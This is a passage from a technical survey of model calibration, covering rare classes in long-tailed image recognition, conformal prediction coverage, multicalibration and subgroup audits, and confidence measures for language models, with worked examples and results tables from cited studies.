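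A low ECE on familiar images, even after recalibration, is therefore weak evidence that a world model's classifier will be calibrated in fog. Direct evidence requires labelled images taken in fog. With enough of them, engineers could fit a separate temperature for foggy conditions, such as the 4.9 in the earlier example, and switch to it whenever fog appeared. Researchers have proposed a more general method that learns to predict the right temperature from several kinds of data. Roschewitz and colleagues call its central assumption highly impractical because engineers would need data that already included the shifts the system would meet.

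## Rare classes in long-tailed image recognition

A classifier can fail even on a clear picture if its training data had few examples of that class. Real image collections are usually long-tailed, meaning a few classes hold most of the images and many classes hold only a handful each. Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, has thousands of images of some species and very few of others. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* that most of its threatened species, which matter most for monitoring biodiversity, have few images.

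### Why common classes win

A network trained on long-tailed data learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Suppose the training set holds 500 photographs of red deer and 5 of horses, and a horse photograph is 20 times as likely as a deer photograph to show only a dim shape at dusk. In data with the same mix, deer still outnumber horses five to one among these dim images, so a calibrated network should answer "deer" with 83% confidence. If the network is then tested on equal numbers of deer and horses, 95% of the dim images will show horses, and it will be 83% confident in an answer that is right 5% of the time.

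If that were the only problem, dividing each probability by its class's share of the training set and rescaling the results to add up to 100% would fix it. This correction lowers the 83% for deer to 5%.

But training adds errors of its own, including one that Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*. The last layer of a classifier holds a set of weights for each class, and larger weights can produce higher scores. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score rises, so training keeps increasing the weights. It does this far more often for common classes, and their predicted probabilities end up close to 100%.

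Rare classes also have so few training photographs that some views, such as a horse from behind, may be missing. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) tested classifiers on camera-trap photographs. On a test set unlike the training data, the best network misidentified every horse, even with adjustments for class imbalance. When the whole body was not visible, it usually labelled them red deer or domestic cow.

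Broad pretraining helps on some long-tailed tasks. *LIFT+* (2025) reports that CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, beats most conventional long-tail methods without any training on the task. But it does poorly at distinguishing the 8,142 species in iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs. This result and the camera-trap result concern accuracy, so they do not show whether the networks' probabilities were calibrated.

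### Calibration error on balanced tests

Zhong and colleagues removed images from the CIFAR-100 training set so that the most common class had 500 images and the rarest had 5. They kept the same number of images in every class of the test set. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on the reduced training set, then adjusted its last layer using samples drawn equally from every class. The network classified 41% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 0.363.

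Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the ECE to 0.225. Zhong and colleagues then updated the network's batch normalisation and added label-aware smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct label, with larger reductions for more common classes. The target was 60% for the most common class and 90% for the rarest. With all three changes, the ECE fell to 0.048 and accuracy rose to 47%.

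*Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) varied the degree of class imbalance. The table gives the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The paper's method sets a separate temperature for each image, with higher temperatures for images whose confidence ranks low among the calibration images.

| Commonest class to rarest | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Their method |
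|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.038 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.486 | 0.443 | 0.051 |

Ordinary temperature scaling hardly helps when the training data are imbalanced. Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, attribute this to the mismatch between an imbalanced training set and a balanced test set. In the deer example, a temperature fitted to the training mix would not change the 83%, because that figure is correct for that mix.

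The same mismatch makes the 0.486 error hard to interpret. Balancing a test set means selecting images by outcome (their true class), so even a network that was perfectly calibrated on the natural mix could be poorly calibrated on the balanced one. The error is a real failure for anyone who will use the network where all classes are equally common, but it may largely disappear where classes occur in their natural proportions. Thinning also leaves only about 11,000 of the 50,000 training images, so some of the increase may come from having less data.

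These figures also do not show which classes cause the miscalibration, because each is a top-label ECE computed over all classes together. Researchers commonly call classes with more than 100 training images "head", those with 20 to 100 "medium" and those with fewer than 20 "tail", and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still reports results by these groups. Zhong and colleagues say that head and medium classes are more prone to overconfidence than tail classes, but their evidence is a plot of predicted probabilities without the corresponding accuracies. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the largest errors to medium classes, but they sorted the images by confidence, not by class frequency.

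A low ECE can mislead too. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes networks trained on a ten-class sample with a 30-to-1 imbalance. Several gave every class a probability close to 10%, so their ECE on a balanced test set was small even though their accuracy was only about 16%.

### The probability of a class and confidence on its members

Class-wise calibration applies the ordinary calibration test to the probability a network assigns to one class. Of all the images the network gives a 20% chance of showing a certain rare orchid, one in five should show it. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) contrasts this with full multi-class calibration, which conditions on the whole list of probabilities.

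A different measurement is how much probability the network gave the orchid on only those images that show it. This groups cases by outcome, so even a perfect forecaster can appear to fail, like the doctor who forecast a 10% chance of illness for patients who then fell ill.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used the second measurement on models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. About 7% of the patients had gastrointestinal haemorrhage. For this condition, a model that used only hospital records had an ECE of 0.006 over all patients, but 0.916 over those who had it and 0.069 over those who did not. Lechuga López and colleagues interpret such gaps as severe overconfidence that does not show up in the overall ECE.

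A forecaster who gave every patient a 7% chance of haemorrhage would be calibrated, but would score 0.93 on patients with a haemorrhage and 0.07 on the others. The model's scores imply that it gave these groups average probabilities of 8.4% and 6.9%. It barely distinguished between them, which is a serious weakness in a diagnostic tool, but its probabilities were about right.

Confusing the two measurements can make a model worse. Lechuga López and colleagues also trained a model that combined the records with chest X-rays, and tried giving extra weight to patients with the rarer conditions. The extra weight reduced the error among patients with the condition but raised the ordinary ECE, averaged over conditions, from 0.021 to 0.049.

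Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, measured class-wise calibration in four networks that identify birds from spectrograms, which are images of sound. Two were mostly underconfident and two mostly overconfident. To the researchers' surprise, calibration seemed better for the rarer species.

A low calibration error on a rare class can be misleading, because absolute errors tend to be small when an event is rare. If a bird species calls in one recording in a thousand, a network that always assigns it a 0% chance has a calibration error of only 0.001 but never detects the species.

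### Conformal prediction and the classes it misses

A plant app could show a short list of possible species instead of a single answer with a probability. Conformal prediction produces such lists and guarantees how often they contain the right answer on average, even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose the app's designers want the right species on the list 90% of the time and have 19 labelled photographs that the network did not train on. They score each photograph as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct species. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th, which is 0.85 in this example. For a new photograph, the app lists every species with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives 60% to field maple, 25% to sycamore and 10% to plane, the list is field maple and sycamore.

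This works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the correct species is on the list.

However, the guarantee holds on average across all photographs, not for each species. If rare species make up 5% of the photographs, the lists could omit the right answer for all of those and still achieve 90% coverage, as long as they included it for 94.7% of the rest.

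Coverage can be low even for classes that are not rare. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) applied standard conformal prediction to ImageNet, whose classes are roughly equal in size. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each class from its own calibration images. At a coverage target of 90%, though, a class with fewer than nine calibration images has no usable threshold, so it must be on every list. Ding and colleagues proposed a compromise that pools classes with similar score distributions. In the table, "gap" is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and "length" is the average number of labels on a list. The columns show the average number of calibration images per class.

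| Thresholds | ImageNet, 10 images: gap / length | ImageNet, 75 images: gap / length | iNaturalist, 10 images: gap / length | iNaturalist, 75 images: gap / length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 5.2 / 1.9 | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.0 / 3.1 | 7.0 / 3.2 |
| One per class | 7.7 / 354 | 2.8 / 4.2 | 8.7 / 469 | 4.8 / 55 |
| One per cluster | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 6.9 / 3.1 | 5.3 / 3.8 |

Pooling works well when there are plenty of images to pool. But the iNaturalist test used 663 families of species, each with at least 250 images, so it left out the truly rare classes.

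The 2025 study of Pl@ntNet-300K kept them in. With a single threshold and a 90% coverage target, the lists averaged 1.57 species, but 421 of the 1,081 species had coverage of 50% or less. With a separate threshold for each species, none had coverage that low, but the lists averaged 780 species. Dividing each probability by how common the species is, much as in the deer example, reduced the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180, and the lists still averaged only 2.57 species.

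Some of those 421 species may have scored low by chance, since many had only one or two test images. But if every species really had 90% coverage, chance alone would, on average, put at most about 205 of them at 50% or below. The shortfall is therefore real, but it does not prove that the network was miscalibrated, because class coverage is also measured by grouping images by true label. Even with perfect probabilities, the shortest lists that reach 90% coverage on average come from a single probability cut-off, which can exclude species that are rarely the most likely answer. A botanist looking for an endangered plant still has good reason to want a different cut-off.

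*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees average coverage across classes, counting each class equally, so one class can still have low coverage if others have high coverage. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses the classifier's learned weights for each class to predict thresholds for classes without calibration images. The researchers tested it on ImageNet classes whose calibration images they had deleted, but the network had still trained on those classes normally. Weights learned from only a few images follow a different pattern, especially on Pl@ntNet-300K, so the method may not work as well for rare species.

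### What twenty photographs can show

Suppose a test set has 20 photographs of the rare orchid, and the app's lists include the orchid for 18 of them. The observed coverage is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage is 68% to 99%.

Checking calibration requires a different set of 20 photographs, those the network labels as the orchid. Suppose its average confidence on these is 90% and 16 of the labels are correct. The interval for its true accuracy runs from 56% to 94%, so the network could be well calibrated or overconfident by more than 30 points. Even if all 20 labels were correct, the interval would extend down to 83%. With 80 correct out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%, enough to show that the network was overconfident.

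Many classes have far fewer than 20 test images. In Pl@ntNet-300K, 69% of species have fewer than ten, and in iNaturalist 2018, 90% do. Having few calibration images also makes class-specific thresholds less reliable. Ding and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a class with its own threshold, based on ten calibration images and a 90% coverage target, has about an 11% chance of true coverage below 80%.

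*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) takes a cautious approach, giving extra protection by default to any diagnosis with too few validation examples. If there are also too few calibration examples to set a threshold, the diagnosis stays on every list of possible diagnoses. This is safe, but with hundreds of rare diagnoses the lists would become too long to be useful.

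Another option is to pool the rare classes. One method compared in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) calibrates common and rare classes as two separate groups. Fifty rare species with 20 images each would provide 1,000 images, enough to estimate their average coverage to within about two percentage points. But the average could be 90% even if the lists always missed five of the species.

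## Whether calibrated models stay calibrated on subgroups

A hospital knows a patient's age and which scanner it used before a model predicts anything, whereas a plant's species is unknown until someone identifies it. Engineers can therefore measure calibration on groups defined by traits like age or scanner and correct the probabilities where they are wrong. Researchers disagree about how often a model that is calibrated overall needs such a correction.

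### Calibration on many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. Suppose a lender gives every member of a community the same probability of repaying a mortgage, equal to the community's low average rate. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but they would shut out the members who could easily repay. If the lender can recognise those members from their records, requiring calibration on them as a separate group forces it to give them a higher probability.

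For the formal definition, let p*(x) be the true probability of the event given everything known about case x, and let f(x) be the model's prediction. The model is α-calibrated on a group S if, for every value v that it outputs,

|E[p*(x) | x in S, f(x) = v] − v| ≤ α,

where E is an average and up to a fraction α of the group may be left out. The model is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. The groups may overlap, so the same patient can count as a woman, as a diabetic and as someone over 80.

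Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration. It requires only that the average prediction in each group match how often the outcome occurs in that group. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% risk of illness, and a model predicts a 100% risk for half of them and a 0% risk for the other half. The model is multiaccurate on this group but as overconfident as it could be. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires predictions to match outcomes separately at each predicted value.

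### The repair algorithm

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divides each group into narrow ranges of predicted probability. For every combination of group and range that holds enough cases, it compares the average prediction with the frequency of the event in labelled data. If they differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts all the predictions in that combination by the difference. It repeats this until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

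Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of delay for every journey a delivery robot makes. The journeys are split equally among dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights. The engineers want the model to be calibrated on all journeys, on night journeys and on wet journeys.

| Step | Dry day | Wet day | Dry night | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of delay | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Original prediction | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
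| Raise night journeys by 10 points | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Lower all journeys now at 20% by 10 points | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Raise wet journeys now at 30% by 10 points | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Lower night journeys now at 30% by 10 points | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The original model is calibrated on average, since the four true rates average 20%. The third repair creates a new failure. The 30% prediction was correct on average when it applied to all night journeys. Once the wet ones move to 40%, only dry nights remain at 30%, and their true rate is 20%. The algorithm therefore has to return to groups it has already checked.

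The repairs can't go on forever, because each one lowers the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, which can't fall below zero. Shifting a share b of all cases by a gap d lowers it by b × d². In the example, the distance falls from 0.015 to zero in steps of 0.005, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.0025. The same argument shows that, with enough data, calibrating a model on groups need not make it less accurate.

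### How much data repair needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds with a number of labelled cases proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. This is an upper limit on the data needed, so real problems may need less, but it indicates what is expensive. Halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. Adding groups costs much less. Twenty yes-or-no features define 87,440 groups by one to four conditions each, and going from 20 groups to 87,440 multiplies the requirement by less than four. It does multiply the running time by thousands, because the basic algorithm checks each group in turn.

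Adding groups also has little effect on the amount of data needed to measure the worst failure. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows that this measurement's error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups and score ranges. This holds even when all the labelled cases are positive.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, explain that the data needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially with the number of classes, making it infeasible for more than a few. They propose a condition for which the data needed grows only polynomially. It requires both y − f(x) and f(x) × (y − f(x)) to average about zero in each group, where f(x) is the prediction and y is the outcome. Under this condition, the average of f² in a group can exceed the average of p*², where p* is the true probability,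 by at most a small tolerance. Predictions therefore can't be more extreme, overall, than the true probabilities justify. The model that gives people with a 50% risk either 0% or 100% satisfies multiaccuracy but fails this test.

### What repair achieved on nine datasets

Hansen and colleagues tested how much repair helps in practice by running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with many different settings. They used five tabular datasets (income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgage applications and medical visits), two text datasets (online comments and Amazon reviews) and two image datasets (celebrity faces and slides of lymph-node tissue). In each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women in the income data or reviews containing the word "book". The smallest groups held just over 0.5% of the data.

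They compared uncorrected models with models repaired by ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups, or by multicalibration, using either the original algorithm or a newer family of algorithms from 2023. The table gives the ECE for MEPS, a medical survey.

| Model | Overall, uncorrected | Worst group, uncorrected | Worst group, isotonic regression | Worst group, original repair | Worst group, newer repair |
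|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.088 |
| Random forest | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Decision tree | 0.067 | 0.261 | 0.196 | 0.122 | 0.156 |
| Support vector machine | 0.143 | 0.376 | 0.231 | 0.122 | 0.156 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.277 | 0.544 | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.156 |

Repair made no statistically significant improvement to the first three models, which were well calibrated overall, but greatly improved the last three, which were poorly calibrated. The other tables gave similar results, except that on the mortgage data repair lowered the worst-group error of even the first three types of model by 0.03 to 0.07.

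With the original algorithm, every model had a worst-group error of 0.122 and an accuracy of 83.5% on MEPS. Hansen and colleagues varied the share of the training data set aside for repair from 5% to 100%. The most likely explanation for the identical results is that the winning setting used all the data for repair and left none for training the underlying model. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 17% of the people in MEPS are positive cases, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The repaired models barely beat that, while the uncorrected neural network was right 86.4% of the time.

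Hansen and colleagues conclude that models calibrated overall tend to be "relatively multicalibrated", though the neural network's ECE on MEPS was nearly five times as high in the worst group as overall. Some of the difference is probably noise, because MEPS covers only about 11,000 people and small samples inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05 on groups of 200 people spread evenly over five bins with risks of 10% to 50%, and the highest ECE among 10 to 20 such groups would be higher still.

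Tax and colleagues used a measure that accounts for chance. For each group, they find the range of predictions with the largest accumulated gap between prediction and outcome, then divide that gap by a measure of random variation. A perfectly calibrated model scores about 1.6 on a large group. The highest score across many groups for a logistic regression on MEPS was 3.9, which they consider weak evidence of miscalibration. The logistic regression in the table had the same worst-group ECE as the neural network, 0.106, so that figure does not prove a ten-point error. But an error that large can't be ruled out in the smallest groups, because with 55 people (0.5% of the dataset) the margin of error around a 17% risk is about ten points either way.

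Repair helped more on text and images, lowering worst-group calibration error in five of six experiments. Hansen and colleagues measured the error in these experiments with a version of ECE that smooths the predictions instead of binning them. The largest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a Vision Transformer on the tissue slides. For a ResNet on Amazon reviews, the error fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy also fell by two points. The smallest reduction was from 0.060 to 0.043, for DistilBERT, a small language model, on online comments.

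Isotonic regression did even better for DistilBERT, lowering the worst-group error to 0.032. It doesn't use group membership, but it can help every group if they all have the same error. If a model is 90% confident and 80% accurate in every group, one correction fixes them all, but it can't fix errors that differ between groups. On the Amazon reviews, isotonic regression lowered the ResNet's overall ECE from 0.039 to 0.005, while the ECE of its worst group fell only from 0.094 to 0.079. This gives stronger evidence than the MEPS result did that good overall calibration can hide a failure, because the dataset is much larger and the overall calibration was nearly perfect.

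The multicalibration algorithms were also awkward to use. Many settings brought no improvement, and the best settings varied by dataset and model. Running the algorithms on the model's own training data sometimes worked, but on the credit data it often raised worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

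### Can ordinary training be enough?

According to Hansen and colleagues, the conventional view is that ordinary training does not produce multicalibrated models, which is why so many researchers have designed repair algorithms. A theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) suggests otherwise. It covers every group that a network of k units can pick out from the input and the model's prediction. Suppose a larger network, with n units, has a squared error within ε of the lowest that any n-unit network could achieve. Then, for any a > 0, the larger network's multicalibration error on these groups is at most √(a + ε) for all but at most (k + 2)/a values of n.

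The proof uses the same kind of correction as the repair algorithm. If the network's error on some group exceeds √(a + ε), correcting it would lower the squared error by more than a + ε and add only k + 2 units. If the original network was within ε of the best for its size, the lowest achievable squared error must therefore fall by more than a when the network grows by k + 2 units. That error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so such large drops can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

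The guarantee is weak for small groups. Błasiok and colleagues multiply a group's average error by its share of the population, so a weighted error of 0.01 could mean that predictions for a group making up 1% of the population are completely wrong. To guarantee an average error of one percentage point in that group, √(a + ε) would have to be 0.0001. If a and ε are equal and k is 100, the theorem then allows about 20 billion exceptional sizes. The network's squared error would also have to be within five billionths of the best possible, which nobody could check.

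Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness. Their theorem does not establish whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds a network close enough to the best, or how much data it would need. The theorem also concerns error over the whole population rather than just the training data. Large image networks can fit their training images almost perfectly and still do much worse than the best possible network on new images.

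This may be why Hansen and colleagues found little to repair in simple networks trained on tables and more in large networks trained on text and images. The mortgage data also fit this explanation, since Hansen and colleagues suggest that the task was harder and left the uncorrected models less well calibrated. The theorem and the conventional view are therefore compatible, because near-perfect training would remove failures on groups that are large and simple enough to describe, but real training often stops short of that.

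### Meta's production models

If a calibration failure on a group means that a model's predictions could still improve, fixing it should also improve ordinary measures of performance. Tax and colleagues tested this at Meta with an algorithm called MCGrad. Engineers give it a set of features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups. It then fits a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. The trees also take the model's prediction as input, so they can find failures that affect only some combination of features and predicted probability. Because correcting the predictions can create new failures, MCGrad repeats the process until another round no longer helps on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

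On one of Meta's platforms, Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that multiplies raw scores by a fitted factor and adds a constant. In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and the MCGrad versions replaced the existing ones. On another platform, they added MCGrad to 120 models. ECE improved for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%, and cross-entropy improved for 89%. In a second test on 65 models, ECE again improved for 86%, but for a tenth of the models it rose by 26% or more. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and found that most had mismatched training and test data.

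These results suggest that models in commercial use often have correctable errors that depend on their inputs. They tell us less about how large the errors were in the worst group, because the production tests did not report errors by group. The models on the first platform were also ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. On the second platform, the baseline models had not been recalibrated, so a simpler method might have produced part of the reduction in ECE.

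Tax and colleagues measured group errors on 11 public datasets, using their chance-adjusted measure and a very large collection of groups. Starting from logistic regression, MCGrad reduced the worst-group error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original repair algorithm. Tax and colleagues say this contradicts Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive.

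Hansen and colleagues, however, measured the size of the worst gap, while Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for it, which grows with sample size. Several of their datasets cover more than a million people. In a group of a million with risks around 30%, a score of 29, the average for the uncorrected models, corresponds to a gap of only 1.3 percentage points. MCGrad may therefore be much better at removing small, widespread errors but make less difference to the largest ones.

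### Chest X-rays and intensive care

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) compares calibration between groups of patients for models based on MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. All the models were somewhat miscalibrated, but calibration did not always differ between groups. When detecting a collapsed lung in one collection of X-rays, the model was overconfident for everyone and slightly better calibrated for patients who already had a chest drain. When detecting an enlarged heart in a second collection, it was about equally overconfident on images from different X-ray machines. Calibration was worst for collapsed lungs in the second collection. The calibration curves for men and women looked alike there, but the model was less well calibrated on images from one machine than on the rest. That machine's images also included the fewest positive cases, so chance may explain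 some of the difference.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for groups less obvious than sex or scanner. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome from each case's features. Cases that many trees sort into the same final branch are similar in ways that matter for the outcome, and an algorithm gathers them into "pockets". They then use separate data to test the average error, in each pocket, of the model being checked. The pockets are fair groups because assigning a new case to one requires only its features, not its outcome.

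Two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable overall calibration error when tested on detecting fluid around the lungs. Yet in one group, with 3% of the images, both underestimated the frequency of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points. An error of 25 points in 3% of cases moves the overall average by only 0.75 points, and errors in the other direction can cancel it. Both classifiers overestimated the frequency by 5 to 8 points in another group, made up mostly of X-rays taken from the front. No group showed a detectable difference between men and women, but about half of the women's images were in groups with too little data to test for one.

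Pockets can also show that an overall correction would do harm. APACHE IVa, a scoring system that predicts deaths in intensive care, predicted 11.0% mortality in a US hospital dataset where actual mortality was 8.1%. The table shows the three pockets that Modenesi and colleagues could test, with a hypothetical correction that multiplies every prediction by 8.1/11.0.

| Pocket | Predicted | Observed | After the correction |
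|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, half of all stays | 5.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% | 15.6% |

The correction would make the overall average right but leave the low-risk predictions too high. If the observed rates are accurate, it would also make the predictions for the other two pockets too low. These rates have wide margins of error, and Modenesi and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

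A model's errors can differ between patient groups for more than one reason. Modenesi and colleagues studied synthetic data based on records from the care-management system whose errors differed by race. They converted its score, which predicted costs, into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, compared with 1.36 observed. But the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a subgroup of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier diagnoses. This subgroup held 49% of the records for Black patients and 33% of those for White patients, so its error affected Black patients more often. Within the subgroup, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Correcting the subgroup as a whole would fix its overall underestimate but leave this gap between Black and White patients.

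### Which groups to check

Nearly any imperfect model is miscalibrated on some group, even if groups can't be defined by which cases the model got wrong. One example is the group of all cases whose true probability is at least ten percentage points above the prediction. Membership depends only on the input, so the group is a real regime, and the model underestimates the risk there by definition. But identifying its members may be as hard as predicting the true probabilities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that calibration on every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, which no small sample can provide. They therefore require calibration only on groups that some simple computation can identify, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

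A search through enough groups will also find failures that are not real. Suppose a model correctly gives everyone a 10% risk, and an auditor examines 1,000 random groups of 100 people. In about two of those groups, at least 20 people will have the event by chance. This is why Modenesi and colleagues look for miscalibrated pockets in one set of data and test them in another.

No way of choosing groups finds every calibration error. In simulations, Modenesi and colleagues planted an error in a region defined by a feature unrelated to the outcome. Their method located it poorly, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while groups based on the model's own past errors scored 0.75. When the region depended on a feature that did predict the outcome, their method did better, scoring 0.87 against 0.69. An audit also depends on recording the right outcome. The care-management score was roughly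 calibrated for costs in both racial groups, so an audit against costs would not have revealed that it understated Black patients' illness.

The claim that a model is multicalibrated therefore means little without the list of groups. A chest X-ray classifier could be calibrated for men, women and every age band and still be 25 points off in a pocket that nobody listed. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered, so MCGrad needs only features. But neither MCGrad nor a pocket audit can use a feature that nobody recorded. If a robot's logs don't include the weather or anything that reveals it, no algorithm can use them to check whether the robot's predictions are calibrated in fog.

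Even if the logs recorded fog, the foggy cases would include smaller groups, such as foggy nights on icy roads, and the p/m bound would apply to those too.

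## Language models on unfamiliar topics, languages and rare facts

People ask language models about almost anything, so no test set can cover every kind of question. Researchers can sort questions by language or subject and test calibration on each group. They first have to decide what to count as the model's confidence, because a written answer doesn't come with a single probability the way an image classifier's label does.

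### Three ways to read confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can estimate its confidence from these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, they usually take the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

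A model's token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers and the confidence it states often disagree. Token probabilities depend on wording. If a model is equally likely to write "7 March", "March 7" and "the seventh of March", each version gets only a third of the probability, although all three give the same date. They also depend on what the model has already written. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and once it has written reasoning that leads to 42, it is almost certain to answer "42", even if the reasoning is wrong. Asking again can expose such a mistake, because the model reasons afresh each time, unless it makes the same mistake in every attempt. A stated percentage is also generated text, so it partly reflects how the model was trained to write about confidence.

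*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared these measures on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and three of factual questions. The average ECE was 0.090 for agreement among 100 answers, 0.197 for the token probabilities of the whole response, 0.268 for stated percentages and 0.296 for the token probabilities of the final answer alone. The last figure may be high because the final answer is nearly certain once the reasoning ends.

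Agreement did best but takes a lot of compute, because the model must answer each question many times. Token probabilities take little compute, but companies do not always reveal them. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders who study frontier models therefore rely mostly on the percentages that models state.

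These percentages depend on the prompt. Hsiao had language models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, and added two instructions to the prompt. One warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past, and the other told it to argue for both answers before choosing. Together they reduced the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.089 to 0.038. Newer models kept their accuracy, while older ones lost some.

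### How post-training affects calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice tests. OpenAI reported the same for its pretrained GPT-4 in 2023, but found that calibration was much worse after post-training.

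Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each possible token its true frequency. Post-training often rewards responses that people prefer, or answers that a computer can check. If a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence, nothing discourages the model from always stating 100%.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured this effect on two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, that they trained on 30,000 maths problems. One training method rewarded only correct answers. Their own method, CALIBER, also has the model state its confidence before any reasoning and again after answering. The first statement earns more reward the closer it is to the success rate over several attempts at the problem. The second earns more the closer it is to 1 if the answer is right, or to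 0 if it is wrong. Both rewards use squared error, as the Brier score does.

The table gives the ECE of the final stated confidence on new maths problems and on three tests unlike the training data: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each cell gives the ECE before this training, after training for correctness only, and after CALIBER.

| Test | 7 billion parameters: before / correctness only / CALIBER | 30 billion parameters: before / correctness only / CALIBER |
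|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.208 / 0.211 / 0.028 | 0.137 / 0.162 / 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 / 0.609 / 0.093 | 0.248 / 0.400 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 / 0.317 / 0.082 | 0.298 / 0.418 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 / 0.789 / 0.296 | 0.887 / 0.942 / 0.399 |

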